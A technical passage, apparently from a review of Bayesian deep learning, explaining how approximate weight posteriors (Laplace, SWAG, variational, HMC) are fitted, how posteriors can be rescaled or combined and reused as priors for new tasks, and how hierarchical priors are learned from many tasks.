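Here H is the curvature of the training loss, I is the identity matrix and σ² is the variance of the original prior. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide where it is flat. Exact second derivatives take a lot of computation, so people usually estimate H from first derivatives. Duffield and colleagues estimate that a diagonal H requires one extra pass through the data. The penalties Kirkpatrick and colleagues used to reduce forgetting come from a diagonal Laplace approximation. The method's weakness is that it extrapolates from the curvature at one point.

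**SWAG**, which Maddox and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses the weights that training passes through. Once the loss has levelled off, gradient descent continues on small random batches of data with a fairly large step size, so the weights keep moving around the minimum. The method records them at intervals, for example after each pass through the data, and computes three things:

1. The average of the recorded weights, w̄, which becomes the mean.
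2. The variance of each weight around its average, which gives a diagonal matrix S.
3. The last K deviations from the running average, d₁, …, d_K, which give the joint directions.

The covariance is ½ [S + (1/(K − 1)) Σₖ dₖdₖᵀ]. With K = 5, this is the 0.66-gigabyte description above. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues use SWAG to approximate the posterior that they turn into a prior.

The spread SWAG measures depends partly on the optimiser. For a single weight with a quadratic loss and noisy gradients, the variance of the weight's movement is roughly proportional to the step size, even when the data and the prior stay the same. The directions of spread that SWAG finds are therefore probably more trustworthy than the overall scale.

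**Variational inference** chooses a family of distributions q, usually Gaussians, and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. This seems to require knowing the posterior, but an identity gets around the problem:

log p(D) = { E_q[log p(D|w)] − KL(q‖p(w)) } + KL(q‖p(w|D))

The left side is an unknown constant, so raising the part in braces, the evidence lower bound, lowers the last term, which measures how far q is from the posterior. In each training step, the algorithm draws weights w = μ + sε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, computes the loss, and adjusts μ and s by gradient descent. A diagonal Gaussian has twice as many numbers to fit as an ordinary network. In the example of the two weights, the best diagonal Gaussian again has variances of 1/101, so it is just as overconfident about each weight. The search must also be rerun for every dataset, whereas amortised inference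 trains a network to output q directly.

**Monte Carlo sampling** produces a list of weight settings drawn from the posterior. The most accurate version in common use is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). It treats the current weights as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random push, and simulates its motion over the surface of loss plus penalty. It then accepts or rejects the end point using a rule that corrects for simulation errors. If run for long enough, HMC draws from the true posterior, but every simulated step needs the gradient over the whole dataset. Variants that add noise to small-batch gradient descent need less computation but introduce some bias.

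| Method | Extra work | Storage for 23.5 million weights | Density to reuse as a prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, diagonal | One pass through the data | 0.19 GB | Gaussian |
| SWAG, five directions | Further passes at the end of training | 0.66 GB | Gaussian |
| Variational, diagonal | Learns a spread for each weight throughout training | 0.19 GB | Gaussian |
| Monte Carlo, 100 samples | Up to tens of thousands of gradients per sample | 9.4 GB | None until someone fits one to the samples |

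The last column matters most here. A list of samples is enough for model averaging on the old task, but it cannot serve as a penalty on a new task because it assigns no density to the weights between the samples.

### What near-exact sampling found

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on networks of practical design without trying to limit computation, using 512 specialised AI chips. Their main image experiment trained a 20-layer network on 40,960 photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. Each sample took 70,248 simulated steps. They ran three chains of 290 samples each and discarded the first 50 of each chain, leaving 720. Including the discarded samples, this took 61 million gradients over the full dataset, each requiring about as much computation as one ordinary pass through the data.

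Together, the HMC samples classified 89.6% of test images correctly, compared with 83.4% for one ordinarily trained network, 88.5% for an ensemble of 50 such networks and 86.5% for diagonal variational inference. The ensemble's predictions were also closer to HMC's than the variational predictions were, even though ensembles were not designed to approximate a posterior. On corrupted images, however, HMC scored only 70.9%, about the same as the single network and well below the ensemble's 77.0%, so a more accurate approximation of the posterior does not always give better predictions.

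Separate chains agreed much better on predictions than on weights. A standard diagnostic gave little sign that the chains differed for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, but clear evidence that they were sampling from different distributions for some weights. A single chain also produced varied functions without having to jump between isolated peaks. This is moderately encouraging for local approximations, since one connected region can contain much of the useful variety, but the region had a complicated shape that a Gaussian would cover badly.

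### Sharpened posteriors

If the posterior is the right summary of the evidence, making it narrower should make predictions worse. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found the opposite. They raised the posterior to a power,

p_T(w|D) ∝ [p(D|w) p(w)]^(1/T)

where T is called the temperature. T = 1 is the ordinary posterior, and a "cold" posterior has T below 1. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary posterior predicted worse than a single trained network, and accuracy improved markedly once T was below 1/10. On film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. A temperature of 0.1 counts every example ten times and narrows the prior as well, so the double counting that Bayes' rule forbids was improving predictions.

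Data augmentation, which trains on randomly shifted or flipped copies of each image, explains part of the cold posterior effect. The copies carry some extra information, but the usual likelihood still counts each image only once. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) describes the result as underfitting, which a lower temperature corrects. When Izmailov and colleagues switched off augmentation in Wenzel and colleagues' code, the effect disappeared. But Nabarro and colleagues found in 2022 that the effect can persist even when the likelihood treats augmentation properly. More generally, *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) proves that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the effect only if the posterior underfits.

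Crude approximations of the posterior are another cause of the cold posterior effect. Duffield and colleagues trained a network with 2.7 million weights on the film reviews and found a strong effect for diagonal Gaussians but a very mild one for Monte Carlo samples. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compared seven approximations on three image datasets without data augmentation, at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. The effect was pronounced for variational inference, mixed for Laplace and weaker for methods that keep a set of interacting networks.

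The two-weight example suggests why. The diagonal approximation underestimates the variance of each weight but overestimates the variance of their sum, giving 0.020 instead of 0.010, because it ignores that errors in one weight cancel errors in the other. With 100 weights instead of two, the variance of the sum would be about 99 times too large, and a temperature near 0.01 would correct it. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Odgers and colleagues that diagonal variational inference can overestimate the variance of predictions while underestimating that of the weights.

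For a Gaussian posterior, temperature T multiplies the covariance by T. The scaling factor λ also multiplies the covariance, but it is normally above 1, so it widens a reused posterior, while a low temperature narrows it. The two are compatible because a low temperature improves predictions on the task that produced the posterior, and a large λ allows for differences between that task and the next. But both show that the raw spread of an approximate posterior is unreliable, which is another reason to tune λ on held-out data.

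Cheng and colleagues also replaced the Gaussian prior with three other simple priors and found that it made little difference. Because all four priors were generic, this result does not count against learned priors, which Cheng and colleagues say could behave differently.

### Sequential updating with HMC

Kessler and colleagues tested whether a better posterior approximation would make sequential updating work, using a problem small enough for HMC. A network with ten hidden units learned five tasks in sequence. Each task was to separate circles from squares in a plane, and the boundary extended from left to right from one task to the next. When trained on all five tasks together, the network reached an accuracy of 1.0, so one set of weights could solve every task and the updating identity should have applied.

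For each task they ran 20 HMC chains, with 1,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps. They then fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the samples, choosing the number of components on held-out samples, and used this mixture as the prior for the next task. They repeated the whole experiment ten times. Standard checks suggested that the chains had converged, and weights drawn from the mixture were as accurate on the current task as the HMC samples.

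The network still forgot the earlier tasks, and the method did barely better than a diagonal variational posterior. A variational method with a separate output layer for each task did clearly better, which suggests that the separate layers preserved the knowledge and the prior contributed little. A second set of five tasks gave similar results.

Kessler and colleagues blame the mixture for removing probability from regions of weight space that later tasks needed. Suppose the weights that suit both tasks have a posterior probability of one in a million after the first task. Even 200,000 independent samples would miss them 82% of the time, and a density fitted to the samples could then put almost no probability there. Now suppose the second task has 100 examples, and these weights give each correct label a probability of 0.9 where typical weights give 0.5. Their likelihood is then higher by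 a factor of 1.8¹⁰⁰, or about 10²⁵, so exact updating would have moved nearly all the probability to them. A prior therefore has to be accurate in its tails, where samples give the least information. Kessler and colleagues also tried normalising flows, networks that transform a simple distribution into a more flexible one, but these were unstable as priors for HMC.

In this experiment, accurate posterior samples were not enough to prevent forgetting, even in a tiny network for which one set of weights provably works. The experiment did not test whether the prior helped with each new task compared with starting from scratch, so reused posteriors may still be useful for transfer.

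### Treating fewer weights as uncertain

Kessler and colleagues concluded that it is better to avoid distributions over all the weights. They instead use an ordinary network to turn each image into a list of features, and apply Bayes' rule only to the average features of each class. When both methods kept some old examples, theirs reached 93.7% accuracy on a sequence of handwritten-digit tasks, compared with 53.0% for variational updating of all the weights.

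Similarly, a last-layer posterior fixes every layer but the final one. For ten classes, the final layer of ResNet-50 has 20,490 weights, and half of a full covariance matrix for them takes only 0.84 gigabytes. But this posterior is poorly suited to transfer. If the new task has different labels, the final layer must change most, as in Amit and Meir's experiment with shuffled labels. The posterior also gives no information about how far the early layers may move.

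For language models, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) also reduces the number of weights the posterior must cover. It freezes a pretrained matrix W₀ and learns a small correction BA, so that W = W₀ + BA, up to a constant factor on BA. B has few columns and A has few rows. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns and the correction has rank 8, B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) explains that a posterior over B and A is far more tractable than one over W₀. Predictions average over samples of the correction.

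Recent methods differ in which parts they make random. According to *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026), BLoB learns a Gaussian over A and a single value for B, while TFB adds uncertainty to an already trained adapter without further gradient training. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) makes both matrices random and uses a normalising flow, because a plain Gaussian may be too restrictive. *BaLoRA* (2026) gives weights with larger magnitude proportionally more uncertainty, which requires few extra parameters.

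These methods mainly aim to calibrate confidence in predictions, and some would be poorly suited as priors. BaLoRA's rule would keep weights that are near zero almost fixed, even if the training task had not depended on them. *BaRA* (2026) adjusts the rank of the correction to each input, so it does not produce one fixed distribution to use as a prior. Adapters also have their own symmetry, since replacing B with BM and A with M⁻¹A leaves BA unchanged for any invertible matrix M. The weights of adapters trained separately on several tasks therefore need not correspond to one another any better than those of whole networks do.

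Duffield and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters in the last attention layer of Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, on a sequence of books. After each stage, they fitted a Laplace approximation to the adapter posterior and used it as the prior for the next stage. The loss on earlier books stayed low, whereas with plain gradient descent it rose quickly. Like Kessler and colleagues' experiment, this one tested forgetting, but here a simple Gaussian approximation was enough to reduce it.

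### Choosing prior strength on a small network

The first training task also needs a prior, and the variance σ² of that prior affects the posterior passed on to new tasks. In the Laplace formula, the posterior variance is about σ² in any direction where the loss is flat, and large networks have many such directions. Choosing σ² usually means recomputing the posterior for dozens of candidate values, which takes a lot of compute for a large network.

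The best prior variance for a small network's weights may not suit a large network. If an output is the sum of n hidden units of similar size, each multiplied by a weight with prior variance σ², the output's prior variance is proportional to nσ². With σ² fixed, increasing n from 128 to 4,096 makes the output's prior variance 32 times larger.

In *σTransfer*, Bergna, Ruiz Mazo and colleagues (2026) correct for this in two steps. They train both networks with an existing scheme that rescales each layer's starting weights, outputs and step sizes so that training behaves similarly at any width. They then multiply each layer's prior variance by a factor that depends only on the width. They prove that, for a class of simple networks trained for a fixed number of steps, the prior's effect on the outputs converges as the network gets wider. Under further conditions, the best prior strength also converges.

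On handwritten digits, choosing the strength took 1.5 seconds at width 128 and 7,560 seconds at width 4,096. Using the small network's choice raised the large network's test loss by only 0.002. For public language models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, the same strength was chosen on seven of ten tasks, but the median speed-up was only about 2.3-fold because the search already took little compute. The method sometimes reduces accuracy. On a letter-recognition dataset, the search was 32 times faster but the loss rose by 0.078.

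Most of these experiments used last-layer posteriors, and σTransfer still requires computing one posterior for the large network. It also transfers a single number for a generic prior. Bergna and colleagues did not try to transfer a centre or spread learned from training tasks.

### Moving a prior to another architecture

A learned prior over weights is specific to one architecture. For example, it may specify that weight 5,000 is probably near 0.3. In a network with an extra layer, weight 5,000 has a different role, and some weights have no counterpart in the old network. Pretrained weights have the same limitation.

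Functions can be compared even when weights cannot, because two image classifiers with nothing else in common still give outputs for the same image. Sam, Pukdee and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge Priors*, use this to move a prior:

1. Draw many weight settings from the old prior and record each resulting network's outputs on a set of unlabelled inputs.
2. Do the same for the new architecture, using a Gaussian prior with adjustable mean and low-rank covariance.
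3. Adjust the new prior by gradient descent until the two collections of outputs match.

The result depends on what "match" means. Suppose half the functions from the old prior are f(x) = x and half are f(x) = −x. Their average is zero everywhere, so a new prior that always outputs zero would match it. Matching the average squares as well rules this out, but still allows the sign to be random separately at each input. Sam and colleagues' other criterion, maximum mean discrepancy, uses a measure of similarity called a kernel to compare each function's whole list of outputs with every other function's. With a suitable kernel, it can therefore detect when outputs at different inputs don't vary together as they do in the old prior.

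They tested this on priors learned from unlabelled data instead of training tasks. These priors encode rules, such as physical laws or fairness requirements. Networks drawn from the transferred priors followed the rules significantly better than networks drawn from a generic Gaussian. The same procedure should work for any prior that can be sampled, including a SWAG posterior. However, it constrains the new network only on the chosen inputs, so these need to resemble the new task's inputs.

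## How is a posterior fitted on training data turned into a prior for a new task?

A posterior from the training task is usually too narrow for a new task, and it covers an output layer that won't work for the new task. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues deal with both problems in five steps. They start from ResNets trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

1. Run SWAG from the pretrained weights to get a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ.
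2. Remove the old output layer and delete its weights from μ and Σ.
3. Multiply Σ by the scaling factor λ.
4. Add the layers that the new task needs, and give their weights a broad Gaussian prior with mean zero and equal spread.
5. Minimise the new task's loss plus the penalties from both priors, or draw samples from the new posterior.

For classification, the only new part is an output layer. For segmentation, which labels every pixel of an image, the model had a decoder with many new weights, and the learned prior covered only the transferred weights.

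The deletion in step 2 is correct for a covariance matrix but not for its inverse, which a Laplace approximation produces. In the earlier example, two weights affected the output only through their sum, and the inverse covariance had 101 on the diagonal and 100 off it. If the second weight belongs to the old output layer, deleting it from the covariance leaves the first weight with its variance of 0.50, whereas deleting it from the inverse leaves a variance of 1/101, or about 0.01. The smaller variance would be right only if the old output layer stayed fixed at its trained value. The new task discards that layer, so using the smaller variance would restrict the first weight for no reason.

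### The new task's loss

Let w be the transferred weights, v the weights of the new layers and b² the variance of their prior. Training on the new data D₂ minimises

−log p(D₂|w, v) + (1/2λ) (w − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − μ) + ‖v‖²/(2b²)

The last term is ordinary weight decay, applied only to the new layers. The middle term replaces weight decay for the transferred weights. Doubling λ halves the penalty for any move away from μ, so the relative penalties for different directions stay the same.

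Computing the middle term does not require inverting a matrix with millions of rows. SWAG's covariance has the form S/2 + UUᵀ, where S is diagonal and U has one column for each joint direction. With B = (S/2)⁻¹, a standard identity gives

Σ⁻¹ = B − BU (I + UᵀBU)⁻¹ UᵀB

With five directions, the only matrix to invert is 5 × 5, since B is diagonal.

The strength of the penalty is easy to get wrong because the loss above is a sum over examples, while most software averages over them, as Duffield and colleagues recommend. With an average, the penalties must also be divided by the number of examples. Forgetting this with 1,000 examples changes the effective λ by a factor of 1,000. Values of λ from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same convention.

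### Choosing λ

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues hold out part of the new task's labelled data, train with each λ on a grid and keep the value that performs best on the held-out part. They then retrain with that value on all the labelled data. If λ is too small, the prior concentrates on weights that suit the old task but not the new one. If λ is too large, the prior is nearly uniform and carries little information.

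In their CIFAR-10 test, which plotted scaling factors from 1 to a billion, factors that were too small did much more harm than factors that were too large. It is less clear whether this holds for small datasets, as the four-task example suggests. In that example, the pooled posterior was N(1.0, 0.0025), while a fifth task's mean had a variance of about 0.132 around 1.0. The table gives the expected squared error of the estimate for the fifth task.

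| λ | Variance of the prior | Error with 5 observations | Error with 100 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.129 | 0.085 |
| 53 | 0.1325 | 0.080 | 0.0093 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 0.197 | 0.0100 |

With 100 observations, an enormous λ barely increases the error, because the data determine the answer, while λ = 1 makes the error nine times larger than it needs to be. With five observations, the enormous λ is the worst choice. The low error rates in the CIFAR-10 test suggest that it used most of the dataset's 50,000 training images. A large λ is safer for a network than in this example because training starts at the pretrained weights, so even if the prior becomes too weak to matter, the result is something close to ordinary fine-tuning.

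Small datasets also make λ hard to tune. If a network classifies 80% of images correctly, its measured accuracy on 20 held-out images has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, which would hide most differences between values of λ. For their flower dataset, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tuned on the 1,020 labelled images in the validation set supplied with it, although the smallest training sets in the experiment had only five or ten images. A hospital with only ten labelled scans would not have a validation set of that size.

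Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues say that the method needs only one more hyperparameter than standard transfer learning. This is fair when one optimises the weights, since b² replaces the usual weight decay setting. Their sampler also needs a temperature, which they chose from eight values between 1 and 10⁻⁸. At temperatures below 1, the samples come from a sharpened posterior, so the better predictions from sampling do not come from Bayes' rule alone.

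### Tests of the covariance

A useful covariance should let the weights move in directions that don't harm performance on the new task. To check this, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained a linear output layer for CIFAR-10 on top of the frozen pretrained network. They moved the network's weights along the five directions in which the prior is widest and along ten random directions, scaling the steps because some groups of weights are larger than others. The CIFAR-10 test loss rose far less along the prior's widest directions than along the random ones.

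This rules out one way the covariance could have failed, but the evidence is indirect. Moving the weights in a flat direction does not raise the loss, but the test does not show that it helps. A more direct test kept the centre μ and replaced Σ with an equal spread in every direction, whose size was tuned separately. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the learned covariance gave consistently lower errors than the equal spread across training-set sizes, so it adds something beyond the centre.

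They also varied the number of joint directions. A purely diagonal covariance did worst. The error fell as they added directions, then levelled off at a low rank, which was higher for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10. Judging by the axes of the plot, the improvement was only around half a percentage point on each dataset, though they call it dramatic. A handful of directions is enough, which keeps the prior small enough to store and share.

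### Pretraining with and without labels

A prior can also come from self-supervised pretraining, which uses no labels. SimCLR, the method used to pretrain these networks, makes two distorted copies of each photograph and trains the network to match copies that came from the same photograph. Its loss has the form of a negative log probability, so SWAG applies as before.

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues sampled with self-supervised and supervised priors on four image datasets, using five to seven training-set sizes for each. The self-supervised prior had the lower error in all 23 comparisons. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, its error was 21.6%, compared with 24.9% for the supervised prior.

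The results for ordinary fine-tuning suggest that better pretrained weights don't explain this. Starting from the self-supervised weights gave a lower error in 13 of the 23 comparisons, a higher error in nine and the same error in one. The advantage is much more consistent when the covariance is transferred along with the weights. Some of the differences are small relative to the variation between runs, so the overall pattern is better evidence than any single comparison.

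### Optimising or sampling

Fitting the prior requires about 30 extra passes through the pretraining data. One group can do this once and publish the result, as people do with pretrained weights. Optimising with the learned prior takes about as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning.

Sampling takes about five times as much computation as optimisation, because Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues run five chains, but it reduces the error further. With the self-supervised prior, sampling beat optimisation in 22 of 23 comparisons and tied in the other. With 1,000 training images, the error fell from 26.8% to 21.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.9% to 21.4% on a dataset of cat and dog breeds, but only from 8.2% to 7.8% on the flowers. Someone who makes many predictions may still prefer optimisation, because it avoids averaging, which takes ten times as much computation per prediction.

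### Combining several training datasets

With several large training datasets instead of one, the simplest approach is to train one network on the mixture and run SWAG on the result. This requires having all the data in one place. It also weights each dataset by its size, so if one has a million examples and another has 10,000, the smaller one contributes about 1% of the total loss.

Another option is to use the posterior from each dataset as the prior for the next. Exact updating would give the same posterior as training on the mixture. With approximate posteriors, the order of the datasets can matter, because each approximation describes the loss on its dataset only near the weights where training on that dataset ended.

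Duffield and colleagues trained Llama 2 on books in stages, and at each stage they centred the penalty on the latest weights only. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had originally kept a separate penalty for each old task, centred on the weights learned for that task. Ferenc Huszár pointed out in 2018 that this counts early tasks more than once, because the later weights already take them into account.

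The low loss on earlier books shows that the network retained old material, but not that those books helped it learn later ones. Retention and transfer also call for different values of λ. For retention, the goal is the posterior given all the books, so λ should be 1. For transfer, accuracy on the old task no longer matters, so λ can be larger even if that accuracy falls.

### Multiplying separate posteriors

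Sequential updating makes each group wait for the one before. If several groups fit posteriors separately, starting from the same prior p(w), they can multiply them afterwards. Each posterior p(w|Dⱼ) is proportional to p(w) p(Dⱼ|w), so the product of n posteriors contains the starting prior n times. Dividing by the extra copies gives

p(w|D₁, …, Dₙ) ∝ p(w|D₁) × … × p(w|Dₙ) / p(w)ⁿ⁻¹

This holds if the datasets are independent given the weights. For Gaussians, it becomes a rule about precision matrices, the inverses of the covariances. Let posterior j have mean μⱼ and precision Aⱼ, and let the starting prior have mean μ₀ and precision A₀. Then the combined precision and mean are

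A = A₁ + … + Aₙ − (n − 1)A₀

μ = A⁻¹ [A₁μ₁ + … + Aₙμₙ − (n − 1)A₀μ₀]

Take two weights and a flat starting prior, so that A₀ = 0. The first task gives a mean of (1, 0) with precisions (100, 1), and the second gives (0, 2) with precisions (1, 100). Both combined precisions are 101, and the combined mean is

(100 × 1 + 1 × 0)/101 = 0.99 for the first weight

(1 × 0 + 100 × 2)/101 = 1.98 for the second weight

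Each weight in the combined mean is close to its value from the task that determined it precisely. Averaging the two means equally gives (0.5, 1), which suits neither task. If each task's loss is quadratic with these precisions, the total loss is about 63 above the sum of the two minima at the equal average, but only 2.5 above it at the combined mean.

Subtracting the starting prior can fail when the posteriors are approximate. Suppose the starting prior has precision 1 and ten datasets carry no information about some weight. Each posterior should then have precision 1, and adding the ten precisions and subtracting the nine extra copies of the prior gives 10 − 9 = 1. But if SWAG slightly overestimates the spread and gives a precision of 0.8 each time, the result is 8 − 9 = −1, and a precision can't be negative. Laplace approximations avoid this because they keep the curvature of the likelihood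 separate from the prior, so one can add up the curvatures and include the starting prior once.

The product is a version of the pooled posterior, so it assumes that one setting of the weights works for every dataset. It does not widen when the tasks disagree, as in Kessler and colleagues' example with two means, so λ still has to compensate. Each weight must also play the same role in every group's network, so the groups should all start from the same pretrained network.

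### Setting the scales with a bound

*Learning Expressive Priors for Generalization and Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (Schnaus, Lee et al., 2023) replaces SWAG with a Laplace approximation that keeps correlations within each layer. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, and storing even half of their symmetric covariance matrix would take 34 billion numbers. The approximation instead uses two 512 × 512 matrices, or about half a million numbers. One matrix describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. The entry for any pair of weights is the product of one number from each matrix, a structure called a Kronecker product. The approximation ignores correlations between layers, which SWAG's joint directions include.

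The penalty on the new task has the same form as before, with precision F₀ + γI, where F₀ is the curvature from the training task and γ is the precision of the starting prior. After training on the new task, the precision becomes F₁ + F₀ + γI, where F₁ is the curvature from the new task. The starting prior appears only once, as the product formula requires.

A sum of Kronecker products is generally not a Kronecker product, so one update loses the compact form. An earlier shortcut adds γ to each of the two matrices separately. If the matrices were the numbers 2 and 3 and γ were 1, the correct result would be 2 × 3 + 1 = 7, but the shortcut would give 3 × 4 = 12. Schnaus and colleagues instead search for the Kronecker product closest to the sum, improving one matrix at a time. They prove that this almost always converges to the best answer when that answer is unique.

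They also choose the scales α, β and τ by minimising an approximate PAC-Bayes bound on the error rate, rather than by using held-out data. For each layer, the posterior covariance is τ(βF₁ + αF̃₀)⁻¹, where F̃₀ is the prior's precision, α and β weight the prior and the new data, and τ is a temperature. When a classifier gets an example wrong, it has given the correct label a probability of at most ½, so −log₂ of that probability is at least 1. The average of −log₂ over all examples is therefore never below the error rate, and it is smooth enough to minimise. They estimate this average near the trained weights from the curvature they have already computed, so trying new scales requires no further passes through the data.

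This makes it practical to tune many scales at once. A network with five layers has 15 of them, and a grid with five values for each would have about 30 billion combinations. But α can't fully replace λ, because the bound treats the trained weights as fixed, so changing α alters the spread of the new posterior but not its centre. A second version of the method also adjusts the weights to reduce the bound further.

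In the main test, a small network learned a prior from handwritten digits and used it to classify letters in many typefaces. With this prior, the network needed about a tenth as much data to reach the same accuracy as with priors that gave every weight the same spread, whether those were centred on zero or on the pretrained weights. Scales chosen using the bound also gave better guarantees than a grid search over 2,106 combinations shared by all layers. The best guarantee was an error rate below 88.5%, which is informative in the technical sense but only slightly better than the 90% error rate of random guessing among ten classes.

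On eight image datasets with up to 25 images per class, a ResNet-50 prior from ImageNet clearly beat an equal-spread prior. For these experiments, Schnaus and colleagues returned to choosing settings by validation accuracy, and they tried temperatures from 10⁻¹⁰ down to 10⁻²⁸. Multiplying a covariance by 10⁻¹⁰ divides every standard deviation by 100,000, so averaging over such a posterior is hardly different from using a single set of weights. Schnaus and colleagues conclude that the method is mainly useful when data are scarce and a related training task exists.

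### Limiting the change in predictions

The individual weights of a network have no clear meaning, so it is hard to say how far each should be free to move. Abba, Williams and Reich (2022), in *A penalized complexity prior for deep Bayesian transfer learning*, set the spread by its effect on predictions instead. They centre the prior on the transferred weights and give each layer an unknown variance. To see what a variance does to the output, they approximate the network as linear around those weights. Let x be the variance that the transferred weights add to a prediction, divided by the variance already there because of the new layers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without the added variance is then

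KL = ½ [x − log(1 + x)]

which is 0.15 for x = 1 and 3.8 for x = 10. They average this over the new task's inputs and give √(2KL) an exponential distribution. Its density is highest at zero, where the transferred weights do not move at all, and falls at a constant rate. Sampling then infers the variances together with the weights, so the new data determine how loose the prior should be, and no examples have to be held out for the purpose.

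They also tried a version that carries over a diagonal variational posterior from the training task and multiplies each layer's covariance by 1 + τ. This factor is a separate λ for each layer, learned from the data. The distance in this version is between distributions over weights, and it grows with the number of weights. Doubling the variance of one weight adds 0.15 to the divergence, but doing so for 23.5 million weights adds 3.6 million. Unless the rate of the exponential distribution shrinks as networks grow, this prior will in effect prevent any increase in variance.

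On simulated data, the prediction-based prior worked better than the widened posterior. A network first learned a function of 15 inputs from 1,000 observations, then a second function from 30. When the two functions were the same, the mean squared error was 1.09 with the prediction-based prior, 1.48 with the widened posterior and 1.85 with a Bayesian network that ignored the first task. When the second function depended on 15 further inputs, the errors were 1.93, 2.27 and 1.88 respectively, so neither kind of transfer helped.

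The widened posterior had higher error than the other prior in all 12 settings that Abba and colleagues tried. They suggest that its diagonal approximation doesn't encode enough information to learn from small datasets. In the tests by Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, a prior with a learned spread did better than one with only a learned centre, but their covariance also captured how weights vary together. Using a crude estimate of the spread may therefore be worse than not using a learned spread at all.

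### A spread set by hand

Furlong, Salko and colleagues (2025), in *A Three-Stage Bayesian Transfer Learning Framework to Improve Predictions in Data-Scarce Domains*, use a much simpler prior for problems in nuclear engineering. They first train an ordinary network on a task with plentiful data, such as heat transfer in round tubes. They then adjust its early layers until a second network can no longer predict from their output whether an input came from that task or the new one. This step uses the new task's inputs but not its measured outcomes, so it does not count the same labels twice. Finally, they train a Bayesian network on the new task, such as heat transfer in rectangular channels. The prior for each transferred weight is a Gaussian centred on its transferred value, with standard deviation 0.1.

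They describe a standard deviation of 0.1 as moderate to high confidence in the transferred weights, but its effect depends on the width of the layer. If a unit has 100 inputs of size about 1, independent deviations of 0.1 in its weights give its total input a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 inputs, the standard deviation would be 10. Using 0.1 everywhere therefore implies much less confidence in a wide layer than in a narrow one. It also treats weights that the training task determined precisely the same as weights it did not.

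Furlong and colleagues call these Gaussians both a prior and an initialisation. A prior would enter the loss and keep pulling the weights towards the transferred values, whereas an initialisation would only set where the approximate posterior starts, and the penalty would come from some other prior. In a simulated test with 75 training points, their method had an average error of 6.7%, compared with 9.2% for ordinary transfer. But their method also adjusted the early layers, which ordinary transfer did not, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the prior.

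## How can a prior be learned from many separate tasks?

A hierarchical model uses many training tasks to estimate both the centre and the spread of the prior. It needs more than one task because a single task gives no information about how much tasks differ. For a network, gradient descent has to find each task's weights and the prior's parameters together.

### Fitting the hierarchical model

The hierarchical posterior is proportional to p(α) ∏ⱼ p(wⱼ|α) p(Dⱼ|wⱼ). Variational inference approximates it with a product, q(α) ∏ⱼ qⱼ(wⱼ), which gives each task its own distribution over weights. The evidence lower bound then becomes

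log p(D₁, …, Dₙ) ≥ Σⱼ { E[log p(Dⱼ|wⱼ)] − E[KL(qⱼ‖p(w|α))] } − KL(q(α)‖p(α))

where the averages E are over q. Inside the braces is the bound for a single task, except that the prior p(w|α) is now itself unknown.

Most methods replace q(α) with a single best value. Lacoste, Boquet and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Prior*, justify this by saying that the uncertainty that matters is about the weights of a new task. It also saves computation, since a full q(α) would need a spread for every prior parameter. Up to a constant, the last term shrinks to −log p(α), and training minimises

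Σⱼ { −E[log p(Dⱼ|wⱼ)] + KL(qⱼ‖p(w|α)) } − log p(α)

The data influence α only through the KL terms. Suppose the prior gives each weight a mean m and a variance v, and task j's posterior for that weight has mean μⱼ and variance sⱼ². With a flat p(α), the best values are

m = (1/n) Σⱼ μⱼ

v = (1/n) Σⱼ [sⱼ² + (μⱼ − m)²]

The prior becomes narrow for weights that every task determines precisely and on which the tasks agree, and it stays wide for weights on which they disagree. A weight that no task depends on keeps its initial variance, because each sⱼ² then equals v. An approximation that makes the task posteriors too narrow also makes the learned prior too narrow.

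In the four-task example, repeating these updates gives m = 1.0 and v = 0.075, whereas the earlier calculation gave a variance of 0.132. The point estimate leaves out the uncertainty about the centre and underestimates the variance between tasks. For the fifth task, whose five observations average 1.8, using the point estimate gives 1.22 instead of 1.32. The difference shrinks as the number of tasks grows, so a point estimate is risky with four tasks but reasonable with a thousand.

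Storage is the other difficulty. A diagonal posterior for a ResNet-50 takes 0.19 gigabytes, so posteriors for a thousand tasks would take about 190 gigabytes. The methods below avoid this either by describing each task with far fewer numbers or by recomputing its posterior each time training returns to that task.

### A small code for each task

The deep prior of Lacoste and colleagues gives each task a code z, a short list of numbers with a standard Gaussian prior. A generator network shared by all tasks turns the code into a complete set of weights, w = h(z), and the generator's parameters play the role of α. Because the generator is nonlinear, the prior over w can have correlations and curved ridges that a Gaussian lacks.

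The prior and each task's posterior use the same generator, so they differ only in their distributions over z. The KL term therefore compares distributions over a short code instead of over millions of weights. This simplification removes w from the loss, so Lacoste and colleagues dropped the generator and trained one network that takes both x and z as inputs. The prior they carry over to a new task is over functions, indexed by the code, with no explicit distribution over weights.

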